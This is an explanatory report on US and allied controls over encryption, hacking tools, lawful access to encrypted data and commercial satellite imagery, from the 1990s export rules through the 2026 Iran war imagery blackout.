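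The controls also did some direct harm to security. One multinational told the committee that intruders had copied computer files at its support office in China. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules made it hard to install encryption there because the office belonged to a Chinese company. The controls also risked letting foreign companies take over the market, which would leave the NSA knowing less about how the world's encryption products worked.

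### Foreign products and lost sales

Both sides used counts of foreign encryption products, which grew every year. By 1997 the most widely cited survey, by the American security company Trusted Information Systems, had found 656 foreign products from 29 countries, alongside 963 American ones. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted more than 800 foreign products from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

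A foreign buyer could not necessarily replace an American product easily, despite the long list of products. By 1996, Trusted Information Systems had obtained copies of fewer than 10% of the products in its survey and had only brochures for the rest. The committee read some of the brochures and manuals and found basic mistakes. One British product accepted a key of a single character, and the manual for another foreign product suggested that someone called Bill might use "billbum". The committee added that American products were not necessarily more secure. But a determined buyer needed only one good product, and anyone with a copy of a program could reproduce it cheaply.

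Estimates of lost sales varied widely, and most came from groups that wanted the controls relaxed. The Software Publishers Association cited a survey that found $160 million in known losses in 1993. In the same year, the Business Software Alliance said that $6 billion to $9 billion of American companies' revenue was at risk. The Computer Systems Policy Project, which represented computer makers, expected $3 billion to $6 billion in encryption sales to be at risk in 2000, along with $30 billion to $60 billion in sales of associated computer systems. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, predicted that the policy would cost the American economy $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002, including the effect of slower growth in other industries.

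Much of the variation in loss estimates came from what each group counted. If a foreign bank rejects an office program for its weak encryption, a group could count the loss as the value of the encryption feature or the price of the whole program. Customers may also avoid American suppliers without saying why. The National Research Council could not estimate the affected market to within a factor of 100, but it considered even the lowest plausible figure, a few hundred million dollars a year, significant and likely to grow.

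The government's figures were also incomplete. Officials said they approved nearly all licence applications, but companies said they didn't apply if officials had told them informally that a product would be rejected. Some companies would criticise the system only in confidence, because they feared losing their next licence or defence contract. Small companies without export lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out of their products. Large companies could handle the paperwork more easily, but they also had the most foreign revenue to lose.

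### From the Munitions List to the 2000 rules

In late 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. The staff who handled the licences also moved from the State Department to Commerce, so many companies expected little to change. For two years Commerce let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a system for recovering keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine broke DES, which uses 56-bit keys. The administration dropped the key-recovery condition that September, but by then customers wanted 128-bit keys.

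Congress had been slow to help the industry. In 1993 Representative Maria Cantwell introduced a bill to relax the controls, which became part of a larger export bill. According to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, the House Intelligence Committee unanimously removed her provisions in June 1994 after the NSA lobbied heavily. From 1996 other members introduced a series of bills, later called the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act. None had enough votes to override a veto, but in 1999 a SAFE bill passed all five House committees that had to consider it, in versions that partly contradicted one another.

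The bill was headed for a vote in the full House when Vice President Al Gore announced on 16 September 1999 that the administration would make similar changes itself. By acting first, the administration kept the power to change the rules again without asking Congress.

The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single government review, and people who published source code freely online only had to notify the government. But companies still needed licences to sell many other products to foreign governments, and equipment for protecting large communications networks did not count as retail. The NSA's main targets were national communications systems, so it kept the controls that mattered most to it, and it approved the new rules.

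### Why the controls fell

Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History*, credit a sustained campaign by companies, privacy groups and technical experts for the administration's retreat. They wrote for a think tank that wanted to prevent new limits on encryption, so they had some reason to emphasise what campaigning can achieve. But the administration gave in just before a vote it might have lost, which supports their account. Gore was also running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley.

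The biggest change between the industry's unanimous defeat in 1994 and its win in 1999 was the growth of the internet. In 1994 encryption mattered mainly to banks and a few specialist companies, but by 1999 every company that hoped to take credit-card numbers online needed it. Online commerce was probably the main reason a complaint from software exporters became a problem for much of the economy. Lobbying alone does not explain the win, since the NSA had not given up and by 1997 was arguing its case in public. *Keys to the Code* (Government Executive, 1997) reported that the computer industry had "all but shoved the agency into the open".

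The courts seem to have mattered less. Bernstein's victory in May 1999 came four months before Gore's announcement, but it concerned source code, and companies mostly sold finished programs. The 2000 rules' special treatment of published source code does look like a response to his case. If the government had lost in the Supreme Court, the remaining controls would have been hard to enforce, because anyone abroad can turn source code into a working program.

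Foreign competition had its clearest effect a few months later. In 1998 the United States had persuaded the other Wassenaar members to keep controls on mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. European support weakened after reports that an American-led interception network called Echelon was spying on European businesses. In June 2000 the European Union ended controls on encryption trade among its members and with close partners. Washington followed in July to keep American companies from being at a disadvantage.

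Diffie and Landau add two causes that had little to do with campaigning. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but manufacturers would not build strong encryption into it unless they could export it. The administration had also begun to justify the controls by citing terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, and its proposals came to suit police with court orders better than spies sifting foreign communications. The intelligence agencies therefore became less enthusiastic.

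### FREAK and Logjam

The old limits were still causing damage 15 years after the government abandoned them. In the 1990s, programmers added "export-grade" options to the software that secures web connections so that American servers could communicate with foreign browsers limited to weak encryption. Many servers still supported these options long after anyone needed them.

In March 2015 researchers at INRIA, Microsoft and elsewhere disclosed an attack called FREAK. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on which encryption to use. An attacker between them could change the browser's request to ask for export-grade encryption. The server would reply with a 512-bit public key, which several major browsers accepted because of a bug, even though they had not asked for it. The attacker could then work out the matching private key in hours, using about $100 of rented computing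 power, and read or alter the traffic. Many servers used the same 512-bit key for long periods, so one calculation could expose many connections. University of Michigan scans found that 36.7% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable at the time of the disclosure. The NSA's public website was among the vulnerable sites.

Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) described a related attack called Logjam. It used a flaw in the protocol itself to exploit the export-grade version of a different method of agreeing on keys, Diffie-Hellman key exchange. About 8.4% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Most of the vulnerable servers relied on the same 512-bit prime number, so attackers could do most of the computation once and reuse it for each connection. After a week of computation on that number, the researchers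 could break an individual connection in about a minute.

The researchers showed how many servers were exposed, but not that criminals or spies had used either attack. Programmers share the blame, since they could have removed the weak options at any time after 2000. But the options existed only because of the export rules, and by 2015 they were putting both American and foreign websites at risk.

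### Controls on hacking tools

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for breaking into computers. European companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists. The controls covered the technology for developing "intrusion software" and systems for creating, delivering or communicating with it. The term roughly means software that evades a device's defences to take data or run an outsider's instructions.

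Security researchers do much of the same work as spyware makers. To prove a flaw is dangerous, a researcher often writes code that exploits it and sends the code to the company responsible, which may be in another country. In May 2015 the Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required a licence to export the listed items to any country except Canada. Under the deemed-export rule, an American company might also have needed a licence for its engineers to discuss a flaw with a foreign colleague in the same office. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences.

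Commerce received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and withdrew the draft. Security specialists warned that the rule would make computers less secure, whereas companies had complained about the earlier encryption controls because of lost sales. The United States went back to the other Wassenaar members, who agreed in 2017 to exempt the exchange of technical information for reporting flaws and responding to attacks.

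The Commerce Department issued a narrower rule in October 2021. It let companies export hacking tools to most customers without a licence, but kept restrictions on many government customers in countries such as China and Russia. Like the encryption rules of 2000, the restrictions now depended more on who the buyer was than on how powerful the software was.

The rule could do little about spyware made abroad. The best-known supplier, NSO Group, was in Israel, which is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. In November 2021 the Commerce Department instead restricted what American companies could sell to NSO.

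## Government access to encrypted data, 1993 to 2026

The export controls were meant to keep strong encryption away from foreigners. From 1993, American officials also wanted people to use strong encryption only if the government could read their messages when it had legal authority, and they continued to pursue this aim after the export controls were relaxed in 2000. This is still a control claim, because it would restrict products that only the user can open. Police and domestic security services make it more often than the codebreakers who defended the export rules, and say that law-abiding users would lose nothing. Most cryptographers reply that nobody knows how to build such a system without weakening encryption for everyone.

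### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* announced a voluntary programme to encrypt telephone calls while meeting the needs of law enforcement. It centred on the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for secure telephones. The chip's 80-bit keys gave an eavesdropper about 17 million times as many possible keys to try as DES did.

The Clipper chip was designed to give the government access to encrypted calls through key escrow. According to *The Clipper Chip* (Denning, 1993), a technical summary by a computer scientist at Georgetown University, each chip had its own serial number and permanent secret key. For every call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key. The chip encrypted the temporary key with its permanent key, added its serial number, encrypted both with a key common to all the chips, and sent the result with the call.

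Officers tapping the line would use the common key to read the chip's serial number. They would then show their legal authority to two escrow agencies, each of which held a part of that chip's permanent key that revealed nothing on its own. The officers would combine the parts, use the permanent key to decrypt the temporary key, and use the temporary key to decrypt the call. The permanent key would also decrypt every other call on that telephone, including calls outside the dates the court order covered, so users had to trust officials to delete it.

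Officials tried to create a market for the chip. The White House (1993) directed the Attorney General to buy encryption devices with money from forfeited assets, and the White House (1994) offered to let companies export products containing the chip to most countries. But foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the US government held. The algorithm was secret, so outsiders could not check it freely. In December 1993 a coalition of more than 50 communications and computer organisations pressed President Clinton, in a letter circulated by McCandlish (1993), for a policy that would let American companies compete abroad. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80% of Americans who heard a description of the chip opposed it.

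A more basic problem was that escrow was voluntary, so criminals could buy products without it. Government documents released in 1995 showed that officials had privately concluded that escrow would work only if the law required it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that users could defeat the escrow. The proposal had failed by 1996, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. It had helped almost no investigations, because hardly anyone outside the government bought the telephones.

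### The 1994 wiretap law

In 1994, Congress gave the FBI part of what it wanted by passing the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act. Digital switches and mobile phones were making wiretaps harder, so the act required telephone companies to design their networks to let police intercept calls under a court order. But a company did not have to decrypt a customer's messages, or make sure the government could, unless the company had supplied the encryption and held the information needed to decrypt them.

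The law therefore guaranteed that police could intercept communications, but not that they could decrypt them. This mattered little while most calls were unencrypted. In the 2010s, companies such as Apple and WhatsApp began to encrypt data by default, often end to end, which means that only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. A company without the keys cannot decrypt the data for police. The FBI called this problem "going dark" and asked for a solution, but Congress did not pass one.

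### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone, issued by the county, but Apple could not read it without his passcode. The phone imposed longer and longer waits after wrong guesses and might erase its data after the tenth.

In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove these protections. Without them, the FBI could have guessed the passcode by machine. The hardware took about 80 milliseconds to check a guess, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would have taken less than 14 minutes. The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers.

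In the San Bernardino case, the government stressed that it wanted to open one phone. Apple answered that the same software could open others, and that it would have to write the software again for every investigator who asked. Prosecutors did have other locked phones they wanted opened. Two weeks after the San Bernardino order, a federal judge in New York refused to make Apple help with a phone in a drug case.

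The day before a hearing in March, the FBI said an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. It withdrew its request a week later, so no higher court settled the question. The FBI's director, James Comey, implied that the method had cost more than $1.3 million. Officials told reporters they had found nothing significant on the phone.

The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FBI had not consulted all its own specialists before telling the court that it needed Apple's help. The head of one technical unit knew of a contractor who had nearly finished a method for unlocking the phone. When the contractor succeeded, another FBI official was unhappy that the case against Apple could not continue. At least some people in the bureau seem to have wanted a legal precedent as well as access to the phone.

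### Britain's notice to Apple

British ministers have a stronger power than the FBI had. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, they can give a company a secret technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help with investigations. In early 2025, newspapers reported that Apple had received one aimed at Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts most of a user's iCloud storage with keys that Apple does not hold.

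Apple withdrew the feature for British users in February 2025. Without it, Apple holds the keys to most iCloud data and can answer a lawful request for the contents. According to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing the feature. The withdrawal preserved the British government's access and removed a protection for British customers. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that the feature was still available elsewhere in November 2026.

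The notice also caused a dispute with the United States, Britain's closest intelligence ally. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop a demand that would have exposed Americans' data. In October the Financial Times reported that ministers had issued a new order in September. Apple's first legal claim was dismissed after a change of circumstances, and the company brought a second in July 2026.

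For almost two years, ministers said that even confirming the notice existed would harm national security. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that can examine secret evidence, rejected that claim on 19 November 2026. After reviewing press reports and public statements by American leaders, its judges confirmed that Apple had received a notice (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). They said that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew, as quoted in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

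### Proposals in the European Union

The European Union has no law that makes companies decrypt messages for police, but two sets of proposals could move it in that direction. The older is a regulation against child sexual abuse that the European Commission proposed in 2022 and critics call Chat Control. The Commission wanted powers to order companies to scan messages, including encrypted ones. Its supporters cite child protection more than national security, but the technical dispute is the same.

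In July 2026 the EU renewed, until April 2028, a temporary rule that lets companies scan messages voluntarily. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that the rule exempts end-to-end encrypted apps. Negotiators working on a permanent law had also provisionally left out encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

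That exclusion was in doubt again by early December. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, describes a leaked proposal to remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme. The proposal came from the Irish presidency of the EU Council, which represents member governments. The German Bar Association warned that companies could then scan messages on a user's phone before encrypting them. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, explains that the European Parliament wants to limit scanning to suspects and require a judge's approval. Negotiators planned to finish on 8 December 2026, though they still disagreed on the main points.

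On 1 December an open letter with 594 signatories from 34 countries, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), argued that scanning on devices would fundamentally undermine encryption. The encryption algorithm would be unchanged, but a program on the phone would read each message before it was encrypted.

The second set of proposals concerns police access more generally. In June 2025 the Commission promised a "technology roadmap" for 2026 that would identify lawful ways to read encrypted data while protecting cybersecurity. CERT.at (2025), Austria's national computer-emergency team, repeated a colleague's translation of the plan as a roadmap to "a square that is also round", implying that the two goals are incompatible. Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access* notes that the Commission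 did not say it would propose a law requiring companies to break encryption.

### What investigators say they lose

Investigators compare access to encrypted data with a physical search. A judge can authorise police to search a house, open a parcel or bug a car, and a British government spokesperson said after the November ruling that "the online world is no different". On this view, end-to-end encryption keeps police from reading data even when they have a warrant, and a company's engineers have made that choice instead of an elected government.

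Agence Europe's *Lawful access to data by law enforcement authorities* reports that 85% of criminal investigations now rely on electronic evidence. The figure does not measure how many investigations fail because of encryption.

The FBI's best-known figure was more direct, and wrong. Its director, Christopher Wray, said in January 2018 that the bureau had been unable to open 7,775 devices in the previous fiscal year, more than half of those it had tried. That May the bureau admitted that it had counted many phones more than once, because it had added up overlapping databases. The Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. In New York, the Manhattan district attorney reported 423 locked Apple devices over the two years to late 2016. Even an accurate count of locked phones doesn't reveal how many held anything important, or how many investigators could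 do without. (The investigators cannot know either, since they have not read them.)

Individual cases show more clearly what encryption can hide. In December 2019 a Saudi trainee killed three sailors at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. The FBI took about four months to get into his two iPhones without Apple's help, and then found he had been in contact with al-Qaeda for years. Officials said the information helped an operation against one of his associates in Yemen, and they blamed Apple for the delay.

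Child-protection investigators have a different problem, because they depend on companies to notice the abuse. They can't hack a suspect's phone instead if nobody has identified a suspect. Britain's National Crime Agency estimated in 2023 that end-to-end encryption could eliminate 92% of referrals from Facebook Messenger.

Police have sometimes used hacking successfully against organised crime on a large scale. In 2020 French and Dutch police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug traffickers. Europol had counted 6,558 resulting arrests worldwide by June 2023. The case is good evidence that readable messages are valuable to police and that police can sometimes get them without weakening everyone else's products. But targeted hacking is expensive, and it relies on security flaws that police have a reason to leave unrepaired. It has also created a market for firms that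 sell ways into phones, though a mandate on Apple would shrink that market.

Some former intelligence chiefs came to oppose built-in government access to encrypted data. In 2015, Mike McConnell, who ran the NSA when the government proposed Clipper, and two other former security officials argued that the country gained more than it lost from encryption without such access.

### Salt Typhoon

In autumn 2024, American officials disclosed that Chinese government hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into US telephone networks. The White House later counted nine affected companies. The hackers collected call records in bulk, intercepted some calls and texts of people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps.

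The last of these was a direct harm from lawful access. Telephone companies had built interception systems because the 1994 law required them to, and a list of wiretap targets can show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI is watching.

In December 2024 officials from the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advised the public to use encrypted calls and messages. CISA then told senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted communications. The FBI had criticised products with this kind of encryption for a decade, and it still recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, its term for encryption that a provider can open under a court order. But the apps available to most people offered no such access.

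Salt Typhoon is strong evidence that foreign governments will attack systems built for police, but weaker evidence about key escrow. The hackers exploited unpatched equipment and used stolen passwords, and they could have intercepted unencrypted calls even if no wiretap system had existed. A well-guarded store of keys might be harder to break into than a large telephone network, though it would also be a more valuable target.

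An earlier intrusion in Greece fits the argument against access more closely. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders turned on dormant interception software in Vodafone's Greek network and used it to listen to the phone calls of about 100 people, including the prime minister. Without that software, they would have had to build the whole wiretap themselves.

### Dual_EC

A government can also gain access by secretly weakening encryption. The most important suspected case is Dual_EC, a method of generating random numbers. Computers use random numbers to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The NSA backed Dual_EC, and in 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal encryption standards, included it among its four approved generators.

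Dual_EC uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be multiplied by whole numbers. The generator holds a secret number, *s*. At each step it calculates *sQ* and publishes most of the result as its random output, then calculates *sP* to get the next secret number. If whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*, they can multiply the output point *sQ* by *d* to get *sP*, which gives them the next secret number and every output after it. The generator hides 16 bits of each output, but that leaves only about 65,000 possibilities to try. Calculating *d* from *P* and *Q* alone is practically impossible.

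Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described this possibility in 2007 but could not say whether anyone knew *d*. In 2013, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, newspapers reported that the agency had worked to insert weaknesses into encryption standards, and they connected that work to Dual_EC. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of the company's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. NIST withdrew Dual_EC in 2014, after seven years in the standard according to Surf Wiki's *Dual EC DRBG*.

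The NSA has never confirmed a backdoor. If there was one, it had an apparent advantage over Clipper, because no foreign spy could use it without knowing *d*. American intelligence officers call this kind of capability NOBUS, short for "nobody but us".

The case of Juniper Networks, an American maker of network security equipment, showed how that advantage could disappear. Juniper used Dual_EC with its own choice of *Q*. In 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised code in its products, and researchers found that someone had replaced *Q* with a different point in 2012. Anyone who knew the matching *d* could read traffic that Juniper's customers, including the US government, thought was private. Because the design already had room for a backdoor, the intruders only had to change one number and did not need to steal the original secret.

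### The elliptic-curve seeds

After Dual_EC, cryptographers had reason to look again at other unexplained numbers from the NSA. The most widely used were the seeds for a set of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000, which help secure much of the web. Each seed was a long number that a public procedure scrambled to produce part of a curve's equation. This was meant to show that nobody had picked the equation by hand, but the NSA did not explain how it had picked the seeds. It could have tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

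Most specialists thought this unlikely. In 2015, *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, by Koblitz and Menezes, argued that such a weakness would have had to escape decades of outside research. But no one could rule it out. The security engineer Steve Weis asked for the source of the seeds under the Freedom of Information Act, and NIST replied in 2019 that it had no documents, according to correspondence in *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*. The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had made the seeds from a joke sentence about giving himself and a colleague a raise, and had then forgotten the wording.

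The story was wrong. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* reported that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from the computer's clock. Valsorda, who had organised a prize for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result with his own program (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026).

The discovery makes a deliberate weakness very hard to believe. Daniel Bernstein, who had sued over the export rules and later designed a competing curve, had described with Tanja Lange a theoretical attack that required choosing among about 2⁷⁰ seeds. Valsorda calculates that the NSA had at most about 2³⁰, roughly a trillion times fewer, even if it could pick any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable results. However, the method produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published,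 and Valsorda found no good explanation for the gaps.

The NSA could have prevented suspicion of the NIST curves by publishing a few lines of code and a list of dates. It may have lost the records rather than hidden them, but outsiders could not tell which. Nor could they distinguish these harmless numbers from the points in Dual_EC, which the NSA had supplied with as little explanation. Valsorda writes that the speculation damaged confidence in sound encryption. It probably also helped competing designs, including Bernstein's. Valsorda now prefers the NIST curves to Bernstein's, though signatures that can resist quantum computers are due to replace both.

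## Commercial satellite imagery, 1992 to 2026

The US government has restricted commercial satellite images because they reveal things the armed forces want to hide, such as troop positions and bomb damage. As with encryption, this is a control claim that foreign competition has weakened over time. But in 2026, during the war with Iran, the government obtained its widest restriction on images without issuing an order.

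### What the pictures show

The resolution of a satellite image is the width of ground each pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper picture. At 1 metre, an ordinary car fills about eight pixels. An analyst can usually tell it from a lorry, count the aircraft beside a runway and see whether a building is still standing. Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism* judged 1-metre images sharp enough for experts and "even ordinary readers" to identify many kinds of military activity.

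Halving the width of a pixel puts four times as many pixels on the same object. At 50 centimetres, a car fills about 32 pixels, which is often enough to tell a saloon from a pickup truck, and analysts can identify many types of parked aircraft. At 25 centimetres, the car fills about 130 pixels, and windscreens and small holes in a roof begin to show. Connecticut Public (2020) reported that US law limited the detail in commercial images so that nobody could identify individuals. Even at 25 centimetres, a person seen from above covers only two or three pixels.

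Armies also need recent pictures, because last month's image will not show where a convoy is today. Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, has more than 200 satellites that can photograph most of the world's land once a day. No other commercial operator matches that frequency, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review account of the Iran war restrictions. Radar satellites, which send out radio pulses and measure the echoes, can take pictures at night and through cloud.

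### Licences and shutter control

Anyone who operates a private imaging satellite from the United States needs a licence, as does any American who operates one from abroad. The Outer Space Treaty requires governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. In the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, Congress gave the job of licensing these satellites to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). No private company had an imaging satellite when the act passed, according to NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the rule that now governs the licences. The licence covers taking and selling pictures, while separate export rules cover the satellite hardware.

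To get a licence, a company tells NOAA what its satellites will be able to collect, and NOAA consults the Defense and State departments. Until 2020, officials agreed the conditions among themselves, and the company might not see them until the licence arrived. The review took up to 120 days, or longer if officials wanted more time. The conditions, most of which had no end date, could limit how sharp the pictures were, whether the satellite worked at night and where it sent its data.

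In March 1994 President Clinton issued a directive on how detailed the satellite images sold by American companies could be and who could buy them. Russia and France were already selling satellite images, and American aerospace companies wanted to compete with sharper ones. The directive allowed this but created shutter control, the government's power to order an operator to stop collecting or selling images of an area. Officials could accept the sale of sharp images in peacetime because they expected to be able to stop those sales in a war. The Defense Secretary or the Secretary of State first had to decide that the images might compromise national security, international obligations or foreign policy. The Commerce Secretary could then impose limits, and the President would settle any dispute among the secretaries.

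In 1996, Congress passed an amendment by Senators Jon Kyl and Jeff Bingaman that barred NOAA from letting American companies collect or sell images of Israel more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. NOAA applied the limit to the Palestinian territories too. The amendment was an early test of foreign availability, and the limit should have relaxed as foreign images improved. But NOAA kept the limit at 2 metres until 2020, then changed it to 40 centimetres. The European company Airbus had by then been selling 50-centimetre images of the area for years, so a researcher counting destroyed houses in Gaza could buy more detailed images from Airbus than any American company was allowed to sell.

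When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at high resolution was Ikonos, which belonged to the American company Space Imaging. The company had given the press sharp pictures of the ruined World Trade Center the month before. To keep Ikonos images of Afghanistan secret, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to them instead of the government ordering the company to withhold them. The agency paid about $1.9 million for the first month.

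Critics called this "checkbook shutter control". It gave the armed forces pictures they could use, gave Space Imaging a sale instead of a loss, and left news organisations with no order to challenge in court. But it depended on there being only one satellite to buy images from. According to CJR, the government had never formally used shutter control as of May 2026.

### The 2020 rule

Foreign competition grew quickly after NOAA revised its rules in 2006, when there were 25 American licences and about 29 foreign systems. By 2020 there were 73 American licences, and NOAA estimated that more than 250 other foreign systems had started operating or were planned. More than 40 other countries had imaging satellites.

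In 2019 NOAA proposed sorting satellites by how much risk they posed to national security. Companies objected that almost every commercial satellite would count as high-risk, and some thought the plan might set the industry back by decades. NOAA dropped that test, and its final rule, published in May 2020, sorts satellites mainly by whether anyone else already offers substantially the same images.

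| Tier | Who else offers such images | Shutter control | Other limits on operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources outside US licensing, such as foreign companies | No | Only those that the law requires |
| 2 | Other US licensees only | Yes | Consent and notice before taking detailed pictures of other objects in orbit |
| 3 | Nobody | Yes | As in Tier 2, plus possible temporary conditions |

An order to a Tier 1 company would deprive its customers of pictures, but an enemy could buy the same pictures elsewhere. In Tier 2 every seller is under US jurisdiction, so an order could work. NOAA can move a satellite from Tier 2 to Tier 1 when a foreign company can match its pictures. The Defense and State departments can also recommend a different tier on security or foreign-policy grounds.

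The rule also changed who has to justify a restriction. Under the 2006 rules, companies faced permanent limits whether or not anyone could still show a need for them. Now a temporary condition on a Tier 3 satellite lasts one year, usually from the start of operations. The department that requested it can get up to two one-year extensions if it meets a burden of proof. After three years, only the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State can request more time, and neither can delegate the request.

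NOAA expected the armed forces to use those years to learn to protect themselves from the new kind of image, since foreign companies would probably offer it eventually. It also cut the application review period to 60 days and gave up its power to add conditions unilaterally after issuing a licence.

In August 2023, three years after its 2020 rule took effect, NOAA announced that it had removed 39 temporary conditions from Tier 3 licences. It ended the temporary limits on how often satellites could revisit a place and on photographing objects in space, and most of the temporary limits on radar. Before the 2020 rule, NOAA had barred American radar companies from taking images finer than 50 centimetres, while some foreign competitors sold them at 24. After the 2023 change, Umbra, a Californian company, began offering radar images at about 16 centimetres.

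### Whether the limits helped foreign companies

NOAA conceded in 2020 that its security conditions "may have in fact encouraged" foreign competition, and that some operators had arguably set up abroad because American rules were too strict. It was defending a looser rule at the time, so it had a reason to stress the damage done by the earlier ones, but agencies rarely say this about their own regulations.

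The evidence is strongest for radar. Radar images at about 1 metre from German and Italian satellites were on sale by 2008, more than a decade before an American company launched a comparable commercial service. Strict licences were probably not the only reason for the delay, because European governments had helped pay for those satellites. NOAA also pointed out that relaxing limits only after foreigners had caught up would let American companies match their rivals but never surpass them, leaving any market for sharper images to others.

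American companies stayed ahead in ordinary photography for much of the period despite the limits. In 2014 the government began letting them sell images as sharp as 25 centimetres, and DigitalGlobe, a predecessor of Vantor, launched a satellite with a resolution of about 31 centimetres. Airbus did not have a similar one until 2021. Large contracts with US intelligence agencies helped DigitalGlobe pay for its lead. Many of the 40 countries with satellites would have wanted their own regardless of NOAA's limits. The limits seem to have helped foreign companies most where the rules held American images to a lower quality than those already on sale, as with radar and pictures of Israel.

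### The Iran war blackout

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf. News organisations soon used satellite images, many of them from Planet, to report things the Pentagon had not disclosed. On 2 March CNN published an image of a smoking operations centre in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members.

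Reporters also used images and videos to show that an American missile had probably hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, where a strike on the first day of the war killed about 175 people, most of them children. President Trump denied American involvement. According to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), many news organisations later reported that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible.

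On 6 March Planet imposed a 96-hour delay on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. Four days later it extended the delay to two weeks (Arana, 2026, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*). The new restrictions also covered all of Iran and nearby allied bases, according to Payload's *Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions*.

On 4 April Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to voluntarily withhold images of the region indefinitely. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reported that Planet would comply, would withhold images taken since 9 March, and expected the hold to last until the war ended. The company would still release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest.

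Vantor, the other large American provider, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, which is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement that the request went to every provider. Vantor said it was following its own long-standing policy. The policy lets it limit who can order new images or buy old ones of places where American and allied forces are operating, or that their adversaries are targeting. Officials may have seen no need to ask a company that was already restricting its images. Early in the war Vantor released some images to the press, mostly of damage to Iranian sites, but its occasional releases of images of the Gulf soon stopped.

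### What reporters could still see

The delays hurt journalists most in the first few days after an attack. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent evidence matters most in the first 24 to 72 hours, while governments are still disputing what happened. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, said that even a two-week delay forced his team to qualify its findings more heavily. Reporters had few other ways to check claims about attacks, because Iran had blocked most Western media and cut communications, and Gulf governments were detaining people over images of drone attacks.

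Some reporters bought images from Airbus, which charged in the low hundreds of dollars per image. Others used free but much coarser images from Copernicus, the European Space Agency's satellite programme. Reuters used them to identify a suspected oil spill off Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. A single damaged building is harder to find in images this coarse.

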